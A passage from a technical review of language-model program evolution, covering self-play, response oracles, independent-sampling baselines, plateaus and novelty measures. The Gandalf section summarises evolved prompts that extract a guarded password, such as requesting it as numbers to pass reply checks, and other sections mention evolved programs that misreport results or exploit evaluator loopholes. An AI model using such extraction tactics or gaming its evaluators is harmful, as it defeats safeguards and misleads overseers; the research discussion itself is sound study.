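In Digital Red Queen, every warrior plays the same role. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) instead had language models write policies (programs that choose an agent's actions) for two opposing sides. One of the games is Car Tag, in which a fast pursuer with a wide turning circle chases a slower evader that can turn freely.

The experiments compared several versions of the search. The simplest keeps one policy per side and asks the model to improve each in turn after seeing how it did against the other. A novelty version keeps every policy that a model judges to be new, regardless of quality. The combined version, called quality-diversity self-play, adds a policy to the archive if it is of a new kind, and otherwise keeps only the better of that policy and its nearest neighbour. It works like MAP-Elites, except that nobody chooses the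 features in advance. As a control, an open-loop version shows the model a previous policy without any results.

In Car Tag, each method produced 250 policies per side. Only the combined version had strong policies on both sides, but the differences were not statistically significant. The open-loop control, which got no feedback from opponents, wrote better pursuers than two of the human-designed ones. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the model already knew the standard control methods from textbooks and public code. If so, the result is due more to the model than to competition. The evaders are weaker evidence that competition helped, since the open-loop control had trouble writing good ones.

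The combined version also covered more of a map of policies, but this advantage is partly circular because the map is made from embeddings of the code. The search used the same embedding model to find each new policy's neighbours when judging its novelty.

The second task, Gandalf, was chosen because the model was less likely to have already learned the answers. An attacker program sends a prompt to a language model that holds a secret password, then tries to extract the password from the reply. Gandalf has seven levels of defence, and level 7 combines the guards of levels 3 to 6. The table shows the median success rate, over four seeds, of the attackers that each method found.

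| Method | Levels 1–2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and diversity | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Novelty only | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
| One policy per side | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Open-loop control | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feedback clearly mattered here, but the failure at level 7 shows the limits of recombination. No method found an attacker that both disguised its request and got the password back in a form that would pass the checks on the reply. Some attackers got past those checks by asking for the password as numbers, but they asked for it openly, and the checks on the prompt stopped them. Others disguised the request but got the password back in plain text, which the checks on the reply would catch.

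The defences in this experiment never changed, so the attackers were searching against a fixed evaluator. Dharna and colleagues then evolved defenders against 18 of the successful attackers. Every method, including the open-loop control, blocked all the attacks within ten iterations. A test with harmless questions ruled out defenders that refuse everything. They conclude that defence is easier than attack in this game, but the attackers were now fixed and could not respond. The experiment shows that a model can patch known attacks quickly, which is much easier than withstanding an adversary that adapts.

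### Pools of past strategies

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use game theory to combine past opponents more carefully. Every policy in a pool plays every other, and the algorithm calculates an equilibrium, a mixture of policies that no policy in the pool can beat on average. It then looks for the best response to that mixture and adds it to the pool. A policy that beats only weak opponents scores poorly, because the equilibrium rarely uses weak policies.

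In 2025, Bachrach and colleagues used a language model in this loop to write checkers-playing programs, choosing the best of several samples at each step. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, replaced this sampling with repeated refinement or, in one version, with AlphaEvolve. They tested the resulting programs in rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws against 43 programs written by people, most of them competition entries. Random play breaks even on average, even against a predictable opponent.

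The simplest version, which wrote each policy in one attempt, gained 130 points on average against the whole group and lost 67 to its worst opponent. A version that revised losing policies gained 160 and lost 38. The version with AlphaEvolve gained only 50 on average but lost the least to its worst opponent, about 25. The margins of error are large, and AlphaEvolve's loss to its worst opponent is uncertain by about 20 points either way, so its advantage over the revising version on that measure may be luck. The finding that its average gain is much lower is more reliable.

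Hennes and colleagues attribute the pattern to the method's goal. As the pool improves, weak policies drop out of the equilibrium, and the search no longer favours policies that exploit them. The stronger optimiser optimised for that goal most effectively and so became the worst at beating weak outsiders. Gains within the evolved population may therefore not carry over to other opponents, so tests against outsiders are important. On a measure that subtracts the worst loss from the average gain, an untrained language model that simply predicted the opponent's next throw scored 126, slightly above the best evolved version's 122.

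*PolicyEvolve* (2025) uses a simpler rule, admitting a policy to its pool when it wins more than 60% of its games against the policies already there. Each new policy therefore improves on the pool by this measure, but the rule doesn't test whether the policy would beat opponents outside the pool.

### Code and tests

Language models can also write both the programs and the tests in Hillis's contest. Among earlier training methods, CURE uses correct tests to guide improvement in both code and test writing, and UTRL relies on correct code. *CoSPlay* (2026) has the model generate code and tests, runs them against each other, and uses the number of passes to refine and filter the candidates. It needs neither correct tests nor correct code, and it does not change the model's weights.

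Using one model to write both the code and the tests removes the protection that Hillis had. Suppose a user asks for the median of a list, and the model wrongly takes the lower of the two middle values when the list has even length. If it makes the same mistake in the tests, the code passes. Errors in the code and tests are likely to coincide because they come from the same model, so a high pass count can reflect shared mistakes. This resembles a milder version of Ficici and Pollack's equilibrium, since nothing pushes either side to change its answers.

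### Whether these are arms races

In an arms race, an improvement on one side puts pressure on the other, which improves in turn. Hillis's networks and parasites fit this description, and so does Car Tag, where pursuers and evaders change in response to each other. But a tournament among Car Tag's final champions doesn't show whether the contest escalated. To find out, the researchers would have to play late policies against early ones, as Cliff and Miller proposed.

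In Digital Red Queen, a warrior from round 3 can't respond to the round 4 warrior that beats it, and each round passes on only one champion, forming what Kumar and colleagues call a linear lineage. PSRO and *PolicyEvolve* keep more policies in their pools, but also freeze them. Each new program therefore competes against a growing set of fixed earlier programs.

Freezing opponents makes cycles rarer, and an opponent that can't improve can't get so far ahead that newcomers lose all useful feedback. But freezing also removes what kept Hillis's populations diverse, which was that parasites adapted to whatever was common at the time. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve at once in a shared environment. That would restore the pressure on common strategies, but it would probably also make cycles more common again.

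## Diminishing returns and the comparison with independent sampling

When the evaluator stays fixed, scores from different times are comparable, and researchers usually plot the best score so far over a search. The curve tends to climb steeply and then flatten, but sampling without evolution produces the same shape.

### Records by chance alone

In the null model of independent draws from one distribution, the nth draw sets a record with probability 1/n, because each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the highest (*Extremes and Records*, 2019). The expected number of records is about 5.9 in 200 draws and 9.6 in 8,000, so forty times as many draws produce fewer than four more records on average. Individual searches vary a lot around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 records after 200 draws and 2.8 after 8,000, based on the variance formula in *On multidimensional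 record patterns* (2019).

Long stretches without progress are also normal. The highest of n draws is among the first m with probability m/n, and in that case no draw after m sets a record. A run of 200 proposals therefore has a 50% chance of making no progress in its second half, and a 20% chance of making none after proposal 40. The second record comes later than draw n with probability 1/n, and its mean arrival time is the sum of these probabilities over all n, which is infinite. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) shows that the mean is also infinite for later records.

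If selection supplies better parents, later proposals come from a better distribution, so a working evolutionary search should set records more often than the 1/n rate this null model predicts. The model does not predict how large the records are, and it fails for evaluators with few possible scores, where ties are common.

### Splitting a budget between seeds and depth

Let M_i(t) be the running best of seed i, its highest score in its first t proposals. A researcher who runs k seeds uses k × t proposals in total and keeps the best result, B_k(t) = max M_i(t). The same total allows many short runs or a few long ones. In this invented example, the budget is six proposals.

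| Seed | Running best after 2 proposals | After 3 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 8 |

One seed of six proposals scores 8 on average, compared with 7.7 for two seeds of three proposals (averaged over the possible pairs) and 6 for three seeds of two. The single long seed is the best choice here only because of A's late jump from 5 to 9. Without that jump, it would average 6.7, and two seeds would be better.

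In their September paper, Oved and colleagues made this calculation for every possible split of their 40 seeds of 200 proposals each. At the full budget, the best depth was often well short of 200 proposals, such as 60 for EvoX on PRISM and 83 for AdaEvolve on Cloudcast. They conclude that running seeds past the best depth wastes proposals that would improve the score if used for more seeds.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because chance alone could easily produce these early stopping points. When nearly all 40 seeds are in use, the best depth is roughly the depth at which the best program overall appeared. If the 8,000 proposals were independent draws, that program would be equally likely to appear at any depth, and the best depth would average about 100. It averages 122 across the nine combinations of system and task that Oved and colleagues list.

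The results for a tenth of the budget are more informative, because they average over many possible choices of seeds. On transaction scheduling, EvoX did best with 4 seeds of 198 proposals each, while OpenEvolve did best with 13 seeds of 60. On PRISM the difference was larger, with EvoX doing best with 4 seeds of 196 and OpenEvolve with 36 seeds of 22. But the choice hardly mattered there, since EvoX's average seed scored 26.254 and its best of 40 scored 26.256.

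Rankings also changed with the number of seeds. The table gives the expected score with one seed, then with forty.

| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 26.254 → 26.256 | 26.240 → 26.256 | 26.285 → 26.788 |
| Cloudcast (× 1,000) | 1.19 → 1.82 | 1.33 → 1.52 | 1.50 → 1.59 |
| Heilbronn (× 100) | 2.955 → 3.523 | 2.931 → 3.388 | 3.039 → 3.498 |
| Circle packing | 2.6141 → 2.6360 | 2.5472 → 2.6234 | 2.6137 → 2.6358 |

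EvoX's rise on Cloudcast may be partly due to the program that misreported its prices. Heilbronn is a cleaner case because its evaluator is exact. AdaEvolve leads there with one seed, and EvoX leads with forty. Extra seeds help a system more when its results vary widely from seed to seed, so both rankings can be correct for their own budgets.

The forty-seed score in each cell rests on less evidence than the one-seed score, because it is a single observed maximum rather than an average over 40 runs. EvoX's lead on Heilbronn is only 0.7%, so another batch of 40 seeds could reverse it. Oved and colleagues resampled the seeds 2,000 times and found that small budgets often ranked the systems differently from the full budget, but they had to treat the full-budget ranking as correct. Their results are good evidence that one to three seeds are too few to rank these systems, but weaker evidence about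 which system is best.

In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) suggest why seeds differ so much. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with ten seeds on each of three geometry tasks. Each seed made 512 proposals in sequence, each editing the best program so far. The seeds reliably reached high scores on circle packing, but on the other two tasks several stopped at low scores under identical settings. Xing and colleagues suspect that each task has one good family of algorithms, which the model rarely proposes on some tasks. A long seed that starts in the wrong family mostly improves a weak method. If each seed had a 5% chance of starting in the good family, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 seeds did.

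They then divided the calls among ten parallel runs and gave more to the runs that looked promising. Average scores across eight combinations of model and task were 12.3% higher than the strongest island-based system's. The model, prompt and evaluator stayed the same, so some of the low plateaus came from how the search allocated its calls.

### Counting tokens instead of proposals

The number of proposals is also a poor measure of compute. An evolutionary prompt contains the parent program and part of the archive, both of which grow during a run, while an independent sample needs only the task description. In their October paper, Oved and colleagues counted the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in 600 logged runs. Each proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, including retries and the extra calls that some systems make to guide their search, compared with 4,100 to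 6,000 for an independent sample. A comparison at equal proposals therefore gives evolution roughly six times the compute of independent sampling. It also favours some evolutionary systems over others, since AdaEvolve used about 1.5 times as many tokens per proposal as OpenEvolve.

The October paper repeats the comparison, giving both methods the same number of tokens and crediting only programs that pass the audit. Each ratio below is evolution's score divided by independent sampling's score, with the range across the three systems. The last column uses Claude Haiku 4.5 for the two mathematical tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the other three.

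| Task | GPT-5-mini, equal proposals | GPT-5-mini, equal tokens | Other model, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5-mini, evolution's margin over independent sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons, including one where sampling did slightly better. The other three, all on Heilbronn, had margins of 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues explain the difference by the length of the improvement path. On Heilbronn, editing a good program keeps improving it, while on the other tasks a fresh sample is almost as good.

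Changing the unit lowered evolution's average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, despite the sixfold difference in cost. The null model predicts a small change like this, because six times as many independent samples add only about 1.8 expected records. On transaction scheduling, removing the exploits had a far larger effect than counting tokens.

A margin of 5% can also hide a real difference. On circle packing, EvoX's ratio of 1.04 means that the independent samples reached a sum of radii of only about 2.55, while the best known is about 2.636. Researchers on this problem compete over the sixth decimal place and beyond. Doubling the number of samples at the end brought no further improvement. Evolution therefore found packings that independent sampling from the same model did not.

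Oved and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison window favours sampling. The 8,000 samples cover 28 to 48 million tokens per task, about a fifth of what the evolutionary runs used. Evolution's curves were still rising at that point, so Oved and colleagues treat their margins as lower bounds. Token counts may also favour sampling, because reading a prompt usually takes less compute than writing an answer. Xing and colleagues don't count prompt text that the hardware has already processed for an earlier call, which lowers the count when a method asks for many edits to one parent.

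The results on Gemini 2.5 Flash are the strongest reason not to generalise from GPT-5-mini. On the three systems tasks, evolution's average ratio at equal tokens was 1.30 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1.02 with GPT-5-mini. The value of evolution therefore depends on the model as well as the task, because independent sampling is only as good as the model's unaided answers.

### Simple baselines

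*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares evolutionary systems with two much simpler searches. The first is independent sampling. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully and asks for another batch. It repeats this for a few generations and may then start over. Any program that runs can be a parent, whatever its score, so this method is close to a neutral control with inheritance but no selection. It uses scores only to choose the best program at the end.

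Gideoni and colleagues tested four kinds of task, each with the constraint that usually limits it.

| Task | Budget per method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical bounds | $20 of model calls per problem | Conditioned sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 6, independent sampling on 4 |
| Designing agents for competition mathematics | 50 agents tested for the baseline, up to 90 for the evolutionary systems | No clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling |
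| Ten Kaggle machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each | Conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a specialised system, on 6, independent sampling on 2 |
| Ten programming-contest problems | 50 programs each | Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 |

The counts overstate the evidence for the mathematical bounds, because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. Evaluation noise determined the outcome of the agent-design task. Every automated method chose agents whose accuracy fell by more than ten points on new questions, and all of them did worse than simply asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. This mainly shows that a noisy evaluator can hide any advantage a search might have.

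Human input before the search had clearer effects. ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing score in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all the methods they ran reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound much more than the earlier search, which had lowered it only from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

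Conditioned sampling removes selection by score but keeps inheritance. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes nearly the opposite, a form of evolution with very strong selection, a population of one and no archive. The method samples 64 or 512 separate edits of the best program so far from a model, scores them all, and replaces that program if an edit does at least as well.

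Hill Sampling was compared with repeated edits of the original program, using three seeds per method. It did better on circle packing and had the best single result on Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, which asks how small the worst overlap between a function and its complement can be. That result was 0.380898, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, every method got the same top score, about 4% below AlphaEvolve's.

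On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues also tried adding many of the features that other systems use to preserve diversity or combine ideas: keeping several top programs, adding random or deliberately dissimilar ones, splitting the population, and putting several programs in the prompt. None gave a significant advantage, and most reduced the score. However, with 512 edits per round, Hill Sampling already explores widely around its single parent, and the problem needed few rounds of improvement. The result is therefore weak evidence about searches that depend on stepping stones.

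Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) report a much larger comparison in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They tested 30 harnesses, here meaning sets of rules for choosing parents and building prompts, on three mathematical problems with four open models, generating 3.1 million proposals in total. Their baseline was also a search that edits only the best program. For each harness, they estimated how often the best of five runs would beat the best of five baseline runs on at least seven of the 12 problem-model pairs.

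The strongest harness edited the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier program 20% of the time. It won the comparison in 91% of resamples, with a p-value of 0.023. But the best of 30 harnesses would often look this good by luck, and correcting for the number of harnesses raised the p-value to 0.68. The full OpenEvolve designs came last, winning in 3% of resamples. Gupta and colleagues conclude that no fixed harness is reliably better, though five runs per harness may have been too few to detect a modest advantage.

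Their study doesn't include independent sampling, so it doesn't show whether evolution is worthwhile. Like Beck and colleagues' experiments, it tests mechanisms added to selection. Neither supports the idea that archives and islands usually help at budgets of 160 to a few tens of thousands of proposals. So ShinkaEvolve's own test, in which hill climbing stalled while a weighted choice of parents kept improving, may not generalise beyond its task.

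### Where evolution keeps its lead

Several results support evolution more strongly. Xing and colleagues compared a single large batch of independent proposals with searches that spread the same number of calls over several generations. With 128 calls, the best multi-generation search scored up to 0.119 higher than the single batch, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. With 512 calls, the advantage on one task was still 0.115 for the larger Qwen model but only 0.016 for the smaller one, whose scores had levelled off. These gains are somewhat inflated because they compare a single baseline with the best of several generation counts, chosen afterwards.

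System builders also usually find that evolution helps. *CodeEvolve* compares its full system with a simpler evolutionary loop and with a version that repeatedly edits the starting program. The full system had the best average on every benchmark, and the simpler loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match it on packing 26 circles. But the comparison is based on the number of evaluations, and prompts that contain several programs cost more than prompts with one, so the non-evolving version could have made more attempts for the same money.

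Some of AlphaEvolve's results are still far better than those of the simple baselines. On the kissing number in 11 dimensions, it found 593 spheres, while both of Gideoni's baselines stopped at 438. ShinkaEvolve, which also uses an evolutionary loop, found only 402, so the loop by itself doesn't explain the gap. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. Gideoni and colleagues note that models tend to write out the vectors directly instead of extending a known construction, which could limit all three of the weaker searches.

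On the second autocorrelation inequality, where higher is better, the baselines reached 0.874 and 0.880 and the original AlphaEvolve reached 0.896. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a later system that also trains the model during the search, reports 0.947 for that system and 0.961 for a newer AlphaEvolve run, both above the best human result of 0.941. Part of the gap between these two scores comes from the computing time allowed to each candidate program, which was 350 seconds in ThetaEvolve and often several hours in AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known matrix multiplication method for 14 of the 54 matrix sizes it tried and matched it for another 38, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Such results can be credited to evolution only if independent sampling falls short when given the same computing time per candidate and the same expert advice.

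The technology company Cognizant reports a case in which the winning idea came early. *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude that repeatedly rewrote its own program for packing circles. It found an arrangement of 27 circles with a total radius of 2.685979, beating the 2011 record of 2.685350, and Packomania, the site that tracks these records, accepted it. Cognizant then ran every version of the program 50 times. It reports that the first version, which cost about $2.48, could already reach the new record, and that a further $12 of rewriting only raised the success rate per attempt from 10% to 14%.

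Cognizant concludes that the capability came from the model and that self-improvement made it reliable. But the two versions succeeded in 5 and 7 of their 50 runs, a difference that chance could easily produce, so the gain in reliability is uncertain. The company also did not report asking the model for many separate first versions, which would show whether the early success was typical. The account is still a useful warning that a long search can appear to have produced an ability that was there at the start.

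### Three kinds of plateau

A flat score curve can mean that the search has reached the best known answer, that it is stuck below it, or that the budget was too small to tell. New kinds of program can keep appearing while the best score stays the same, so a score plateau is not necessarily a novelty plateau.

Several methods have fairly clearly reached the best known answer for packing 26 circles. ShinkaEvolve, EvoX, AdaEvolve and Hill Sampling all end within a few ten-thousandths of 2.636. Beck and colleagues claim a new record among published methods, but it exceeds ThetaEvolve's by less than one part in a hundred million. They point out that at this precision, whether a packing counts as valid can depend on the order in which a computer does the arithmetic. Further proposals can bring almost no gain on this task, so final scores on it are little help in judging which search is better.

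However, getting the same result from different methods does not prove that it is the optimum. All the methods also reached the same value, 0.3521, for the uncertainty inequality until Gideoni and colleagues changed the formulation. The limit came from the set of functions that the evaluator accepted.

To show that a search is stuck, researchers need evidence that a better answer was available under the same rules. Beck and colleagues found such evidence for their problem about sets. Their best score appeared in the second of 75 rounds and never improved. The null model gives a best score that early a probability of about 3%. The starting program searched sets of integers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and can contain integers in the millions. When they removed that program, used another model and mentioned sparsity in the prompt, the score rose from 96% to 99% of AlphaEvolve's.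 They made all three changes at once, so the separate effects are unknown.

The results on PRISM look similar. EvoX and OpenEvolve both ended at 26.256 with 40 seeds, while AdaEvolve reached 26.788 with the same model and evaluator. Starting from a very good solution can also limit further progress. When ThetaEvolve began from AlphaEvolve's best solution to a related problem, it mostly made small adjustments, and its developers suspect that the solution was already a local optimum, which no small change can improve.

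Missing knowledge or an uninformative score can also stop a search. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* compares evolution with and without material from a literature search. In predicting molecular properties, evolution without this material improved the score from 0.791 to 0.797 in the first generation and then stalled, while evolution with it reached 0.815 by the fifth. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve searches that tended to stagnate or exploit loopholes unless the score gave smooth partial credit. When only complete solutions earn points, a nearly correct program scores the same as a hopeless one, so selection can't favor it.

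The third case, a budget too small to tell, is probably the most common in short runs. Gupta and colleagues found that a run's score after 10% of its steps predicted its final score only weakly, with rank correlations between 0 and 0.47 (1 means an identical order). Halfway through, the correlation exceeded 0.7 for 11 of the 12 combinations. But independent sampling would also produce a high correlation at that point, because half of all runs would already have found their final best score.

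The gains from acting on early scores are better evidence that those scores are informative. In a simulation based on their logged runs, Gupta and colleagues started 12 runs with various harnesses, then kept the best five after a quarter of the steps, two after half, and one after three quarters. This uses as many steps as five full runs. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.54% for five different harnesses run to the end and 84.35% for five runs of the baseline. The improvement is small but fairly consistent, since dropping weak runs early beat running the five different harnesses to the end on 11 of the 12 combinations.

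Researchers with many seeds can test for a plateau more directly by recording when each seed set its last record. If proposals were independent draws, the last record would be equally likely to fall at any point in the run. Over 40 seeds of 200 proposals, the average would be about 100, give or take 9. An average of 50 would show that the searches were stalling, while an average of 150 would show that they were still improving when the budget ran out. A single seed isn't enough for this test, because its last record could fall anywhere by chance.

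## Measuring whether new kinds of candidate keep appearing

The best score in a search can keep rising even when no new kinds of program appear. For example, a circle-packing program might keep its method and only tighten a numerical tolerance, improving each version's score only in the eighth decimal place. New kinds can also keep appearing while the score stays flat, so a score curve is poor evidence about novelty.

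Artificial-life researchers have tried to measure novelty directly since the early 1990s. Random mutation produces new variants endlessly, but most are worthless, so most of the work has gone into deciding which ones to count.

### Evolutionary activity

For Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, a novelty counts if it persists. They divide a system into components, which can be genes, whole genotypes or, in the fossil record, families of species. Each component i has a counter a_i(t), the number of time steps it has existed up to time t, which drops out of the sums when the component disappears. They calculate three statistics from the counters:

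- diversity, D(t), the number of components present;
- mean activity, Σ a_i(t) / D(t);
- new activity, the same sum divided by D(t), but only over components whose counters lie between two thresholds, a₀ and a₁.

The thresholds pick out components that have survived just long enough to suggest that they are useful. Bedau and colleagues set them using the neutral shadow, in which a randomly chosen organism reproduces or dies whenever an organism is born or dies in the real run, with the same mutation rate. Few components last long in the shadow, so beyond some age a surviving component is more likely to come from the real run than from the shadow. The thresholds are just below and just above that age.

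The shadow's activity is also subtracted from the real run's. Without mutation, Echo holds a single genotype forever, and its mean activity rises by one at every time step, which could be mistaken for continued success. The shadow's activity rises at the same rate, so the difference is zero.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All shadows; Echo with extreme mutation rates or little interaction |
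| 2 | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3 | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Fossil record |

A quantity counts as "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far, divided by the elapsed time, does not shrink to zero. A quantity that grows forever like the logarithm of time, such as the expected number of record scores under independent sampling, therefore counts as bounded.

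*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) used Evita, a simplified relative of Tierra and Avida in which programs interact only by competing for space. It found that most gains in copying speed came at the very start of a run, after which the population drifted among equally good genotypes. The neutral version of Evita had more diversity than the real one but negligible evolutionary activity, so counting distinct genotypes alone would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

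Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, claims that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test for unbounded activity. Geb is a grid world of up to 400 agents whose neural networks evolve as they fight and mate. He reports this result in 17 of 20 runs. The run he describes in detail lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. The world was too small for diversity to grow, but mean activity did grow, and he counts that as unbounded too.

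Channon then found two faults in the test. When diversity is bounded, a single component that never dies out raises the mean forever, so he recommends the median. The shadow also drifts, and after a few million steps its components are too different from the real run's for a fair comparison. He therefore resets the shadow at regular intervals to a copy of the real population, so that it shows only what random selection would have done since the last reset. He reports that Geb also passed this revised test.

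It is unclear how much passing the test means, since Maley's unimpressive toy models passed the original version. Channon reports that Stout and Spector later tried and failed to make deliberately unlifelike systems pass the revised version, so it may be less prone to false positives.

### The MODES measures

A shadow run is difficult to set up in many systems because the researcher has to find every point at which selection acts. In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues use a simpler persistence filter, which counts a genome only if it still has descendants t generations later. They also reduce each genome to its informative sites by replacing each instruction in turn with one that does nothing and keeping only the instructions whose loss affects fitness. Two programs that differ only in dead code then count as one.

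They calculate four measures from the genomes that pass the filter:

- **Change** is the number of genomes that were not in the filtered set at the previous time point.
- **Novelty** is the number that have never been in the filtered set before.
- **Complexity** is the largest number of informative sites in any one genome.
- **Ecology** is the Shannon entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of the filtered population with genome i. It is high when many genomes coexist in similar numbers.

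Change and novelty need separate measures. Gurkan and colleagues saw language-model chains flip between two programs, and each flip adds one to change but nothing to novelty.

Dolson and colleagues ran Avida 30 times in each setting, with populations of 500 to 2,000. Change and novelty followed almost the same curve, so the populations seldom returned to earlier genotypes. Novelty declined gradually, presumably because useful mutations became harder to find. Earlier work on Avida had found that fitness keeps rising indefinitely. Together these results are the best example from artificial life of scores rising while novelty falls, although they come from different experiments.

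In a separate test on strings of 20 bits, Dolson and colleagues penalised organisms for resembling one another. The penalty kept new genomes appearing and raised the ecology measure, but the population no longer reached the maximum complexity.

The persistence filter is weaker than a shadow because some genomes pass it by luck. In a well-mixed population of N organisms without selection or sex, it takes about 2N generations on average for the whole population to descend from a single ancestor, so a much shorter filter lets through many genomes that persisted only by drift. In Avida, a filter of N generations seemed adequate, since selection shortens this time.

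### Ten programs over five generations

These measures can give different results, as in the following invented log. Each generation has two programs, and the higher-scoring one becomes the parent of both programs in the next. Letters stand for forms, such as the skeletons that Gurkan and colleagues counted. A new form counts as persisting if the program that introduced it has a child, so the filter is one generation long.

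| Generation | Forms and scores | New forms | New forms that persist | Expected with random parents | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 5, B 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | A 6, C 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 3 | C 8, D 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | C 9, E 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 5 | C 10, C 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The best score rises in every generation, and the total number of forms grows until generation 4. But none of the forms that appeared after C had descendants.

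The neutral control removes selection by assigning each child a random parent. A given program would then be childless with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so each new form would persist with probability 3/4. Random assignment would have dropped both D and E with probability 1/16, so their loss is weak evidence that selection removed them. A real log would need many more such cases. Because the language model was still proposing new forms in generations 3 and 4, weaker selection would have helped more than a prompt that asked for more variety.

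Mean activity quadruples over the run, but most of the rise comes from C staying in the population, which is a small example of Channon's objection to the mean.

### The nearest equivalents in language-model searches

Studies of language-model evolution mostly use simpler measures, and each has a blind spot.

**Cumulative unique forms**, the measure used for the neutral mutation chains, counts every distinct form, however briefly it lasts, so a worthless program counts as much as one with a long line of descendants. The total also depends on what counts as a form, since most of those chains produced far more distinct programs than distinct skeletons.

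The number of filled cells in the MAP-Elites grids from Kumar and colleagues' Core War experiments measures behaviour rather than code. It cannot exceed the size of the grid, so it must level off even if new tactics keep appearing. It also stays the same when a warrior with an entirely new tactic replaces the occupant of a cell. The slowing of behavioural change between rounds was measured separately.

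**Distance from earlier candidates.** Zhang and colleagues measure the novelty of a candidate a as its distance from the nearest earlier candidate, min D(a, b) over all earlier candidates b, using a distance D suited to the task. For delivery routes, they compare the links between cities and ignore where the route starts. Comparing the plain lists of cities would count the same loop as a new solution if it started from another city.

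A measure that compares prompts by their text embeddings may count rewording as novelty. The similarity filter in ShinkaEvolve (Lange et al.) has the same weakness.

Distance to the nearest earlier candidate also shrinks as a run goes on, even if the search has not become less inventive. If candidates are random points in a d-dimensional region, the typical distance to the nearest of n earlier points falls roughly as n^(−1/d). In two dimensions, a hundred times as many earlier points cut it to about a tenth. A decline over generations therefore doesn't show that novelty has plateaued unless it is steeper than independent sampling would produce. Comparing two models after the same number of candidates avoids most of this problem.

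A language model can judge whether a candidate is new. OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 system by Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, writes training tasks for simulated robots as code, and a language model decides whether each task is interestingly different from the most similar ones in the archive. This can catch differences that fixed measures were not designed to detect. However, the model may accept a familiar task in a new setting, such as crossing a beam instead of a bridge, and it compares each task only with the similar ones it is shown. If the same kind of model writes and judges the tasks, it is likely to overlook the same repetitions in both roles. It also judges each task when the task is created, before anyone can know whether its novelty will lead to further new tasks.

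### Data for a proper test

The 2025 and 2026 studies described so far each provide part of a test. Zhang and colleagues measured novelty over 30 generations, but only with selection, while Gurkan and colleagues counted new forms only without selection. Neither group applied a persistence filter, so both included forms that did not last.

Logs of ordinary searches could fill some of the gap. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) collects 121 runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, another open system. The runs contain 10,672 unique programs, 10,479 of which have a recorded parent. A researcher could use those links to find each program's descendants and apply the filter.

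A shadow that resets at every generation, like Channon's, would take little compute to add, because it needs no new programs. As in the ten-program example, the researcher only calculates how often each real program would have become a parent by chance. This tests whether selection favours or suppresses new forms. It can't show which forms the model would have written from parents that the search never used. Finding that out would require rerunning the searches with random parents, which would use roughly as many tokens as the original runs. Those used 275 million prompt tokens and 80 million output tokens for the whole collection.

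Such a test also requires information that many logs lack:

- the code of every proposal, including exact repeats, because a growing share of repeats is a sign that novelty is running out;
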